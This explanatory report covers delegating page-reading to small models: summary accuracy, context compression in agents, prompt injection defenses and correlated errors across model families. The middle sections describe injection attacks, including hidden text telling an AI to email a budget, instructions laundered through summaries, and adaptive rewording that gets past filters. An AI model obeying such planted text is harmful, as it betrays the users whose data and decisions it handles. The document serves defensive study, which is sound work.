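Small losses add up when a decision depends on several facts. If the library needs ten facts and each has a 95% chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survive is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that to 90% would require each fact to survive about 99% of the time. These figures assume that the reader loses facts independently. In practice losses probably cluster, for instance when the software cuts off the end of a page. All ten facts would then survive more often, but a note that lost any facts would tend to lose several.

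The deciding model might not use all ten facts even if it gets the raw pages. Models tend to overlook details in very long contexts, so a good note may sometimes lead to a better answer than the full page.

### How much a better reader helps

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, tested this arrangement in December 2025 with many combinations of models. A reading model received a document and usually a question, and wrote a summary of whatever was needed to answer it. The deciding model then answered from the summary alone. There were five sets of material:

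| Dataset | Material | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Invented medical records of 20 patients | Correct answers |
| FinanceBench | 21,500-token extracts from companies' financial reports | Correct answers |
| QASPER | Research papers on language processing | Correct answers |
| WildChat | Ten past chats for each of 100 invented users | How well a model could predict the reference answer |
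| FineWeb | Web pages of 15,000 to 28,000 tokens | How well a model could predict the reference answer |

The readers were mainly Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The deciding models were GPT-4o, Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 72 billion.

On LongHealth, replacing a Qwen reader of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%. Replacing a deciding model of 70 billion parameters with one of 405 billion raised accuracy by at most 12% on LongHealth and at most 1% on FinanceBench. With readers of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the system scored about four points higher on LongHealth than GPT-4o did when it read the records itself, and reached 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy on FinanceBench.

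The comparison somewhat favors enlarging the reader, because the readers started out very small, while the deciding model was already so large that more size hardly mattered. Enlarging a deciding model from 1 billion parameters to between 8 and 70 billion also helped. The results suggest that a weak reader wastes a strong deciding model, but they don't establish that reader size matters more at every scale. The sample was also small, with 20 questions for each of the first three datasets, though the researchers generated 20 summaries per question.

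Larger readers also wrote shorter summaries. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's summaries were 4.6 times more concise than those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, so writing one took only 1.3% more computation. That estimate multiplies model size by the number of tokens written and excludes reading the document, which accounts for most of the tokens. A team that rents its reader pays for that reading too, so a larger reader still costs more.

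Asking for three, six or nine sentences changed the length of the summaries but had little effect on accuracy. The reader's family mattered more than its size, and Qwen readers did better than Llama readers. Deciding models did no better with a reader from their own family.

### Measuring what a summary keeps

He and colleagues wanted to compare readers without testing every pair of models on every task, so they estimated the mutual information between documents and summaries:

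*I*(*X*; *Z*) = average of log [*p*(*z* | *x*) / *p*(*z*)]

Here *p*(*z* | *x*) is the probability of writing summary *z* from document *x*, and *p*(*z*) is its average probability over all documents. "The patient received treatment" could summarize almost any medical record, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. A summary with one patient's name, dates and diagnoses is far more probable from that patient's record than from another's, so it scores high.

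The researchers took *N* documents, generated *M* summaries of each and calculated

(1/*NM*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ [log *p*(*z*ᵢⱼ | *x*ᵢ) − log((1/*N*) × Σₗ *p*(*z*ᵢⱼ | *x*ₗ))]

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the *j*th summary of document *i*. In most tests every probability also depended on the question. Very small models sometimes assign high probabilities to nonsense, so the researchers usually had a separate model of 7 or 8 billion parameters supply the probabilities. Dividing the result by the length of the summary gives the information per token, which was 5.5 times higher for the 7-billion Qwen reader than for the 1.5-billion one.

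The score tracked usefulness fairly well. For Llama readers on FineWeb, it had a −0.84 correlation with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the correct answer. But the score can't exceed log *N* for *N* documents, which is about 3 for 20 documents. A summary reaches that limit once it clearly matches one document and none of the others, even if it omits the fact the question asks for. The largest Qwen and Gemma readers were close to the limit on LongHealth. The score is therefore more useful for identifying poor readers than for comparing good ones.

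### Three kinds of reader error

He and colleagues divided the readers' errors into three groups of similar size.

The summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3% of cases. For example, one question was about when a patient was first diagnosed with heart disease. The record mentioned a heart attack in 1989, but the summary gave October 1995, the date of a kidney biopsy. The deciding model repeated the wrong date, and nothing in the summary indicated that the date was wrong.

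In 33.3% of cases, the summary contained nothing relevant. In one example, the reader was asked about a heart procedure in May 1995 but described a hospital stay in 2020. The record mentioned the procedure only in a list of other diagnoses. This kind of error is the easiest to notice, and in this example the deciding model gave no answer.

In the remaining 30.4%, the summary left out necessary details. In one case, a patient's cancer had spread to the brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bone. The summary named the brain tumor and the lymph nodes but reduced the others to "multiple metastases", so the deciding model had evidence of other sites but not their locations.

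### A research system at a quarter of the cost

He et al. also built a simple research agent. GPT-4o wrote eight search queries, small Qwen models summarized the results, and GPT-4o combined the summaries into a report. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the system achieved 99% of GPT-4o's score from the raw search results, at 26% of the API cost. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 2.3% higher than GPT-4o alone, at 28.1% of the cost.

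He and colleagues describe the 99% as accuracy, but the benchmark graded reports on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well they followed instructions, so a fluent report with a wrong date could still score well. The test covered 20 research tasks. The cost excluded the computers that ran the readers and 12 cents per task for web searches.

### Newer tests of small readers

The models in most of these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025 and don't reason before answering. He et al. ran a first test with Qwen 3 models that do reason first, and larger readers again did better. Today's small commercial models are probably much better readers than a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, so a larger reader may now improve results less.

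Satish and colleagues tested newer models in September 2026. Their agent ran on Qwen3.5-35B and tried to fix 25 bugs, three times each, with a model periodically summarizing its history. When the agent's own model wrote the summaries, 53.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 37.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and 28.0% for Gemma-4-12B. The choice of summarizing model still matters, but size doesn't fully explain the results, since the 12-billion-parameter model did worse than the 9-billion one. Neither smaller model made the runs faster. They may not have been any quicker than the agent's own model, which uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

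The differences nearly disappeared when software first removed old tool results by a fixed rule and a model then summarized the rest. Success rates were 68.0% with the agent's own model, 62.7% with Qwen3.5-9B and 66.7% with Gemma. With so few tasks, gaps of that size could be due to chance.

Training can also make a small model a good reader for one kind of work. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACON*, trained models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on summaries by GPT-4.1. When these models summarized its history, an agent kept over 95% of the accuracy it had with GPT-4.1's summaries. On two of the three benchmarks, GPT-4.1-mini also worked well as the summarizer without such training.

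*When Less is More* (2026) found that larger readers can be less faithful to the text. It trained models to compress text into a short series of numerical vectors, from which another model reconstructed the original. The larger models tended to replace unusual facts with expected ones, such as changing a white strawberry to a red one. At fourfold compression, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters preserved 84% of facts that contradicted common knowledge, while one with 32 billion preserved 74%. These vectors are very different from written notes, so the result doesn't contradict He and colleagues. Still, a team could test its reader on pages with a few surprising facts.

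### Losing track in long runs

When an agent repeatedly summarizes its own history, each new summary is partly a summary of the last one, and the agent acts on it. Kang and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-4.1 on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Spotify. With its full history, the agent succeeded on 56.0% of tasks and took an average of 16 steps. With a general instruction to summarize the history, it succeeded on 43.5% and took an average of 24 steps.

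Summarizing each long tool result as it arrived, which is closer to what WebFetch does, was about as harmful. Success fell to 42.3% on AppWorld and from 76.8% to 55.8% on OfficeBench, which tests work with documents and email.

Kang and colleagues then improved the instructions automatically. Their system, ACON, finds tasks that the agent completes with its full history but fails with the summary. A strong model compares the two records, identifies what the summary lost and rewrites the instructions to keep that kind of information. An optional second round shortens the summaries based on what the agent used in successful runs. This raised success on AppWorld to 56.5% and reduced the largest context by 26%. Across all three benchmarks, the reduction was as much as 54%.

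Despite the average, the agent did worse with ACON on the harder AppWorld tasks, succeeding 30.2% of the time compared with 39.7% without any shortening. It still needed 23 steps, and the cost per task fell by only 14%, from 33.1 to 28.5 cents, before any discount for cached input. In a separate test with a smaller agent, runs took 20% longer. When ACON shortened tool results instead, the cost fell by 18% but runs took 39% longer.

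Missing facts explain only part of the harm that summaries do. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries did harm even in AppWorld, where an agent can look up most information again. The researchers stopped runs at 590 points where the software was about to summarize, then continued each one from the same state with either the recent record or the summary. On the first action after a summary, the agent made about 11 more failed calls per 100 attempts than it did with the recent record. It then repeated more of its earlier calls.

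Agents also often failed to stop when they had finished. At the last step of a task, under a limit of about 2,000 tokens, an agent with a summary stopped 44.6% of the time. It stopped 66.6% of the time with the full history, and 77.2% with only the most recent messages, kept word for word. A summary can apparently preserve the facts without making clear how far the agent has got in the task.

Min and colleagues also improved the instructions for summarizing, by comparing how many failed and repeated calls followed different summaries. With the MiniMax-M3 model and a limit of 4,096 tokens, their instructions raised success on AppWorld to 77.1%. Other ways of shortening the history reached 62% to 71%, and the instructions from ACON, which had worked well with GPT-4.1, were at the bottom of that range. The full history reached 85.7%. Min and colleagues' instructions carried over to a second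 model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which succeeded on 84.5% of tasks with them and 82.7% with its full history. A team that changes its agent's model should therefore test its summaries again.

### Fewer tokens, longer runs

Satish and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with nearly 35,000 attempts across three open-weight models and 65 ways of shortening an agent's history. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, several methods cut the Qwen agent's token use to about a third, but the runs took 20–80% longer because writing summaries took time and the agent sometimes needed extra steps. Eleven of the twelve methods in the main comparison also lowered the success rate, by 5 to 13 points. Some methods even raised the estimated bill, because a rewritten history loses its prompt cache.

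The simplest method often worked best. On bug fixes, the Qwen agent solved 53.7% of tasks when old tool results were replaced with a short placeholder, compared with 53.0% with the full history. The placeholders also reduced token use by 43% and estimated input cost by 29%. With free-form summaries, the agent saved a similar number of tokens but solved only 42.0% of tasks, and the estimated input cost fell by 7%. An agent that sees a placeholder can usually reopen the file if it needs the old result, whereas a summary may give no sign that something is missing.

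Keeping the most recent steps word for word also helped. All three models solved 7 to 9 percentage points more of the bugs when the software summarized only the older part of the history in a fixed format than when it summarized everything.

An agent can solve about as many tasks with a shortened history as with the full one, yet fail on different tasks. With one shortening method, the agent solved 52 of 100 bugs, compared with 53 with the full history, but these included seven it had missed with the full history and left out eight it had solved. A company should therefore test a shortened history on its own most important tasks. These experiments also shortened the history much earlier than many products do, often at 15,000 tokens or less, so an agent with a million-token window would face the problem less often.

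### Keeping a way back to the page

Exact quotations are the cheapest safeguard because ordinary software can check each one against the page. Anthropic's API can attach the cited passage and its position in the document to each claim. Checking quotations catches invented or altered wording, but a genuine quotation can still mislead if the next sentence qualifies it. WebFetch's 125-character limit on quotations, if it still applies, leaves room for a price but perhaps not for its conditions. Checking quotations also doesn't reveal missing facts, and in He and colleagues' analysis, 64% of errors were summaries that omitted the answer or gave too little detail.

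A form with a separate field for each fact the deciding model needs makes some omissions visible. If the small model must fill in "import limit" or write "not found", the deciding model can look again for whatever is missing. General headings are less useful. In Satish and colleagues' tests, summaries with fixed headings such as "Files Examined" did about as well as free prose with two models and five points worse with the third.

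Links to the source help only if the deciding model or a person opens them. A vendor may change its page before then, so the software should save a copy of the page with each note and link to the relevant passage.

An agent that can retrieve the raw text on demand can correct more errors than one given only quotations or links. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) gave an agent a compressed version of a long text and a tool that restored any part to its original wording. The agent did substantially better with the tool than with the compressed text alone. Asking the small model follow-up questions also helps. When He et al. had a large Llama model question a small one for three rounds, the second round added information but the third did not.

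All of this works only if the deciding model flags a possible gap in the notes. It is safer for the software to open the original pages at set points, for example whenever the agent has narrowed the choice to two products. Reading four raw pages with Opus would cost about 16 cents. Even then, the agent may already have eliminated the best product because of an incomplete note, so it should treat anything a note doesn't mention as unknown rather than as a no.

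Spot checks are a weak safeguard for a single run. If 4 of the 40 notes contain a serious error, checking five at random gives a 43% chance of finding at least one bad note, and checking ten gives a 70% chance. Over many runs, however, a team can use the checks to estimate how reliable the reader is. If the team checks five notes in each of 20 runs and finds ten bad ones, the true error rate is probably between 6% and 17%. The team can then decide whether to pay for a stronger reader or give the deciding model the original pages.

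## Hostile instructions in text that a small model reads first

A small model can leave a fact out of a note by accident, but the author of a web page can also try to mislead it on purpose. Suppose one of the 40 pages in the library's research contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to recommend a particular vendor and email that vendor the library's budget. The librarian would never notice this instruction, which is called a prompt injection, but a model that reads the page might follow it.

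The attack works because a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, including the librarian's request, the developer's instructions and the web page. Vendors mark the source of each part and train their models to ignore instructions in documents. The marks make a model less likely to follow those instructions, but can't block it from doing so as a file permission could. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

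Planted instructions already appear on ordinary websites, but rarely. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for known phrases, then reviewed the matches. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. If an agent read 40 random pages per run, roughly one run in 3,000 would include an injected page. An agent researching products doesn't choose pages at random, though, and shopping sites had elevated rates even among popular domains. The search could also find only wording that the researchers had thought to look for.

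Many of these injections seem to come from site owners who want to confuse or detect automated visitors, for example by asking for random numbers. The full collection, which drew on two further sources, contains 15,387 injections. About 1,500 of them were meant to improve somebody's reputation, a motive a software vendor would share.

### What a reading model changes

A reading model lets the developer keep hostile text away from the tools. Haiku needs no tools to write a note, and it doesn't have the budget, so it can't email the budget even if a page contains an instruction to do so. The instruction can do that harm only if it is still there in the 300-token note that Haiku writes for Opus. Haiku also reads each page in a separate call, so a line on one page can't affect the notes on the other 39. If Opus kept all the pages in its record instead, it would reread that line at every later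 step.

But a small model may be easier to mislead than a large one. Its note to Opus also lacks the white text, odd placement and other signs that might have exposed the hostile instruction. Opus may be more likely to act on the note because it comes from the library's own system. A misled small model can also write a flattering note, which contains no instruction for Opus to refuse.

In an invented example, Opus obeys a planted instruction on a raw page 2% of the time, and Haiku passes on 20% of such instructions in its notes. If Opus obeys 5% of the instructions that reach it in a note, the attack succeeds 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of the time, half as often as without Haiku. If Opus trusts the notes more and obeys 15%, the attack succeeds 3% of the time, and the library would be safer without Haiku.

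Suppose the deciding model obeys a share *b* of raw injections and the reader passes on a share *p*. The reader helps only if the deciding model obeys less than *b*/*p* of the injections that the reader passes on. In this case, *b*/*p* is 10%.

Small differences in attack success rate matter because an attacker can try repeatedly. Over 100 independent attempts, a 1% success rate gives a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 3% rate gives a 95% chance.

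### How a note gains authority

The way the software presents relayed text partly determines how readily the deciding model obeys it. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested the prompts and code that nine programming agents use to summarize their own history. Five first join the whole conversation into one plain text, and with these, a line planted in a file or web page ended up in the summary as the user's own instruction 87–100% of the time. This never happened with the other four, which record the origin of each message in a separate field.

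The summarizing model worked as intended when it copied the line, because the software had already lost track of where the line came from. A simple agent working from the summary of a full context window then ran the attacker's command in about 20–40% of tests. A check in ordinary code that compared the summary with what the user had typed caught 77% of false instructions and wrongly relabeled 2% of legitimate content.

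A summary can gain false authority even without an attacker. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies agents whose summaries of their own work contain rules that nobody gave them.

Using a reader can also bypass the deciding model's training against hostile instructions. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.1, has a separate input channel for untrusted data and was trained to ignore instructions there, which brought successful injections close to zero on its benchmarks. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) points out that this defense assumes the model reads the untrusted data itself. The paper is about agents that exchange internal states instead of text, but the warning also applies to written notes. If the software delivers Haiku's note as a message from the user or a trusted colleague, Opus has less reason to be suspicious. The software should deliver the note as a tool result,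 with the web address of the page Haiku read.

### Are small models easier to mislead?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections they had found. They presented each injected page in four formats and asked 13 models to summarize it, for a total of 5,200 runs. They counted an injection as successful if the model followed it instead of summarizing the page.

| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Pointed out the injection | Failed to give a usable answer |
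|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The format of the page mattered as much as the size of the model. On plain text, small models followed 8.0% of the injections, and the other groups followed 2.4% to 3.4%. Nearly all the groups did better when they received the page's HTML code, which can show that a line is invisible to human readers. However, small models often failed because the code was too long for them. The plain-text result is the most relevant for a reading model, since tools like WebFetch strip out most of the code before the model reads the page. In six runs, the model warned about the injected instruction but still followed it.

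These injections were mostly crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the collection. The experiment supports the idea that small models are easier to mislead, but it didn't measure how often an otherwise normal summary repeats a planted instruction, or how often a second model then obeys it. It therefore doesn't provide the 20%, 5% or 15% used in the invented case.

In tests of agents with tools, however, smaller models attempted or completed the attacker's action less often than larger ones. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested attacks on 15 open-weight models in AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated workspace, chat, banking and travel accounts. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 7% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and 30% of the time against the one with 32 billion. Among Gemma 4 models, the rate rose from under 1% for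 the smallest to 38% for the largest. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) found that a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted the attacker's action in 64% of attacks, compared with 84% for one with 7 billion.

The likely explanation is that an attack on an agent counts as successful only if the model makes the right tool call, which weak models often can't do. The smallest Qwen3 model completed only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks. A reader without tools can do harm without that skill, just by writing something false. Aljumaily and colleagues also found that a warning in the prompt reduced the smaller model's obedience to hostile instructions only from 67% to 65%, while the larger model's fell from 86% to 55%. Telling a very small reader to ignore instructions in the text may therefore achieve almost nothing.

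A model's developer can matter more than its size. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 89 programming and system tasks in which a hint the agent needed appeared beside an irrelevant but harmless instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the instruction 94% of the time. GPT-5.5 ignored it only 27% of the time, less often than the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano (34%). Gemini 3.1 Pro also ignored it less often than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (12% compared with 28%).

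Mane ran a similar test on his own equipment, and a local model followed a harmless instruction planted in a project's README file in 16 of 20 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, and Mane reports no comparison with a larger model. README files also often contain genuine instructions for people working on the project, so the model may have treated the planted one as legitimate. Still, the result suggests that a team shouldn't assume its local reader will ignore such text.

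### Current vendor figures

Anthropic's results have improved quickly, at least for its larger models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports the share of attack attempts that succeeded against browser agents. Without extra safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%. A team that uses the model on its own as a reader may not have those safeguards.

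The Decoder reports that no attacks on the later Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The vendor ClawSouls quotes other models' results from the same chart in a blog post, *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*: 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 60.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 60.8% for Grok 4.5. Luna and Flash are cheap models that a team might well choose for reading, but Grok 4.5 did no better, so size doesn't explain the gap.

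These figures make it harder to justify a reader as a security measure. If the 15 attempts were independent, a 2.0% rate would mean that each attempt on Opus 5 succeeded about 0.13% of the time. A reader that passes on 20% of injections would reduce the risk only if Opus obeyed fewer than 0.7% of the relayed instructions. A team with a very resistant deciding model should therefore add a reader to save money rather than to improve security, and use other defenses to preserve that resistance.

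### Quarantining the reader

In 2023 Willison proposed a stricter way to divide the work, known as the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model has the tools and receives the user's request but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output and gives the privileged model only a label for it, such as "summary 7". The privileged model never reads summary 7 but can have the software show it to the librarian.

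WebFetch and the library's note-taking system don't follow this pattern, because the main model reads what the small model writes. The pattern requires keeping that text from the main model as well as taking away the small model's tools.

The full pattern keeps planted text away from the model that has the tools, so an attacker can't give that model orders by rewording the text. The attacker can still corrupt an answer that the plan relies on, which Dongol (2026) analyzes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. For instance, if the plan is to email whatever address appears on a vendor's contact page, a hostile page can supply the wrong address.

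Under this rule, a model can't compare 40 products because it isn't allowed to read their descriptions. The library could relax the rule by letting through only fixed fields, such as a price, an import limit and a yes or no for phone support. These fields can't contain instructions, although their values may be false.

CaMeL, a successor that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, preserves more of the agent's usefulness. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. Special software runs the program, tracks where every value came from and checks each tool call against rules. For example, if an email address came from a web page, a rule can stop the agent from sending private files to it. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a result in which a system with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

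Small models do much worse at writing these programs. When Xu and colleagues used the same open-weight model to write the program and to read the text, CaMeL completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks on average, while undefended agents completed 59.4%. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of its runs. A mixed stack has an advantage here because the strong model can write the program and the small one only has to read.

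A simpler measure is to remove dangerous tools before the agent reads anything from outside. Dongol gave computer-checked proofs that this stops planted text from leaking any private data that the agent wouldn't have disclosed anyway. The proofs assume that each injection causes a single tool call, that the private data doesn't affect when the model obeys, and that the software never restores the tools. If the agent reads a page before losing its email tool, the attacker has a chance to act in between. An agent restricted this way can't read a message and then reply to it. The proofs cover only leaks, not other unwanted actions.

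### Filters that clean the text

A filter is meant to remove planted instructions from text without changing the agent's design. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to copy a document but leave out any instructions that don't belong there. They took about 19,000 harmless examples, each a request with accompanying data, inserted an instruction from another example into the data, and trained the filter to return the original data. They also included unaltered examples so that the filter would learn to leave harmless text alone.

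DataFilter reads the user's request along with the document. An early version that read only the document blocked every attack in AgentDojo by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including items on the user's to-do list.

DataFilter worked very well against standard attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent, the two strongest attacks on AgentDojo succeeded about 42% of the time without a defense and at most 0.2% with the filter. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. The filter added less than 0.05 cents and 0.6 seconds per task.

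DataFilter did much worse when a strong language model that knew about the defense kept rewriting the planted text to get past it. The attack succeeded on 83% of tasks with DataFilter, 93–99% with the four other defenses tested, and 100% with no defense. Some of the successful versions presented the planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker this well informed unrealistic but useful as a worst case.

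A team can also use a general model to filter tool results. The firewall in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a model the user's task and a tool's output, and tells it to return the output without any unrelated instructions. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) uses one module to extract only the data the agent needs, in a fixed format. When the agent needs a longer passage, a second module removes any instructions it finds there. More reasoning made the first module safer and more useful but caused more mistakes in the second, so a better model won't necessarily filter free text better.

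Filters also work less well on long documents. *MINE* (2026) tested an attack designed to get past a filter that removes passages unrelated to the user's question. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of questions, where accuracy was 85%, and 23.2% of the time on a version with longer documents, where accuracy was 65%. A low attack success rate doesn't by itself show that a defense is useful. Two other defenses let through few attacks in the test only because they discarded most of the text, which left their accuracy below 25%.

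*PISanitizer* (2025) reports that its filter also held up against the adaptive attacks it tested. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues that broke 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had reported attack success rates near zero. A filter is also a model reading hostile text, so it can't guarantee protection.

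Any defense that removes instructions can also remove ones the agent needs. Mavali and colleagues tested six defenses on their tasks and found that suppressing irrelevant instructions also suppressed hints the agent needed to finish the job. This matters more for a programming agent, which has to learn how to build a project from its README, than for an agent comparing prices for a library.

### Plans fixed before the agent reads

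CapLite, the defense that Xu and colleagues developed, lets the agent read hostile text but limits what it can do afterward. If the librarian asks the agent to read a vendor's price list and email a summary to the director, it works like this:

1. A planner receives only the librarian's request and the tool descriptions. It lists every action that will change something, in this case a single email. No later step can add to the list.
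2. A reader looks up the information with tools that can't change anything.
3. A model fills in the missing details. It can take recipients, amounts and destinations only from the librarian's request, but it can write the body of the email freely.
4. Ordinary software checks the action against the list and the request before carrying it out.

Planted text therefore can't add an email or redirect one to an address the librarian didn't give. The guarantee holds even if the attacker controls everything the model writes, because the final check doesn't involve a model. Xu and colleagues compared CapLite with CaMeL and three other defenses in which the agent's own model writes the rules that the software enforces. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, except the attack counts, which are totals.

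| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

Two more attacks that the researchers designed specifically against CapLite also failed every time, in 168 and 104 attempts. Fixing the plan in advance proved necessary, because 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the researchers let the planner add actions after reading.

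CapLite completes only about half as many ordinary tasks as an undefended agent. In 43% of the failures, the small model's plan left out an action that the task required. The plan also can't change in response to what the agent reads. CapLite has to ask the user whenever a recipient appears only in a document, so if the librarian had asked the agent to email whichever vendor it recommended, the agent would have had to stop and confirm the address. A stronger planner would probably leave out fewer actions, but every CapLite run used one model for all the roles.

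### When the summary itself is the attack

CapLite doesn't restrict what the final answer says, which leaves the library exposed because its agent's main product is a recommendation. If a planted line leads Haiku to call a weak product "the safest choice for small libraries", Opus receives that claim as an ordinary opinion. No tool call breaks a rule, and a filter that checks Haiku's note for instructions will find none to remove.

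Aljumaily and colleagues found the same gap in a simulation of an agent that an attacker fully controlled. Their strictest software check stopped every severe action, but 23.1% of the attacks still had some effect, such as a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write. They rated the average harm at only 0.69 out of 10 because their scale depends on which tool the agent uses, not on what it writes. A false report could leave the library using the wrong software for years. Adding human review of actions that came after the agent read untrusted text lowered the simulated harm by 62%, though this figure depends on assumptions about how often reviewers miss things.

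The library can reduce the danger by limiting what a vendor's page can influence. For example, it can take the price and technical limits from that page, but take opinions about quality only from other libraries' reviews. Opus also gets another chance to notice planted text when it opens the finalists' original pages to check for anything the notes left out.

The library can also test its own two models together. It could add a harmless line, such as a request to mention a particular color, to copies of 1,000 real pages and count how many of these lines reach Haiku's notes. Having Haiku read all the copies would cost a little over $1. If Haiku passed on 20% of the lines, the library would have 200 notes for testing how often Opus follows a relayed instruction, enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 15%. Some of the copies should contain requests for praise instead, so that the library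 can compare the notes on them with the notes on the original pages.

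## What differences between families add and what they break

Having Gemini check Claude's recommendation helps the library only if the two models make mistakes on different claims. If both misread a price list in the same way, Gemini will approve the mistake, and the check will make the library more confident in a wrong answer.

### Error correlation

Suppose two models each judge 1,000 claims about catalogue software as true or false, and each is right 90% of the time. The error correlation, ρ, measures how much their 100 errors overlap. It is 0 if one model's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both models make exactly the same errors. For error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of claims that both models get wrong is

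*p*₁ × *p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both error rates at 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Error correlation | Both models wrong | Only the first wrong | Only the second wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second model exposes fewer than half of the first one's errors. It also disagrees with the first model just as often when the first is right. A disagreement is therefore a reason for the library to open the original page, but it doesn't show which model is right.

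The formula also shows that a checker's accuracy can matter more than its family. A checker that is right 95% of the time and has a correlation of 0.36 with the first model shares about 29 of that model's errors, while one that is right 90% of the time shares 33, even though its correlation is only 0.26.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that this disagreement reveals a failure, which would stay hidden if both models gave the same wrong answer.

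### How much models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On Helm, a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

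Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points on the Helm leaderboard and 6.6 on a second leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Models sold under different company names can even make nearly identical errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

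Some of this overlap may come from the tests. Many models may choose the same tempting wrong option, and when the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly all appear to make the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question whose official answer was B but which every model answered D. The same paper found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude share confident errors, but it had only 12 such cases.

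Newer measurements also show only a modest advantage from changing families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine companies on a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder benchmark, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. If two models are each right 90% of the time and one checks the other, lowering the correlation from 0.53 to 0.46 would raise the share of errors that the checker exposes from about 42% to 49%.

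Chen also argues that correlations between pairs of models can mislead a team that combines many models. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on a question that all of them get wrong. In a test of 67 models, every one failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the share predicted from those correlations.

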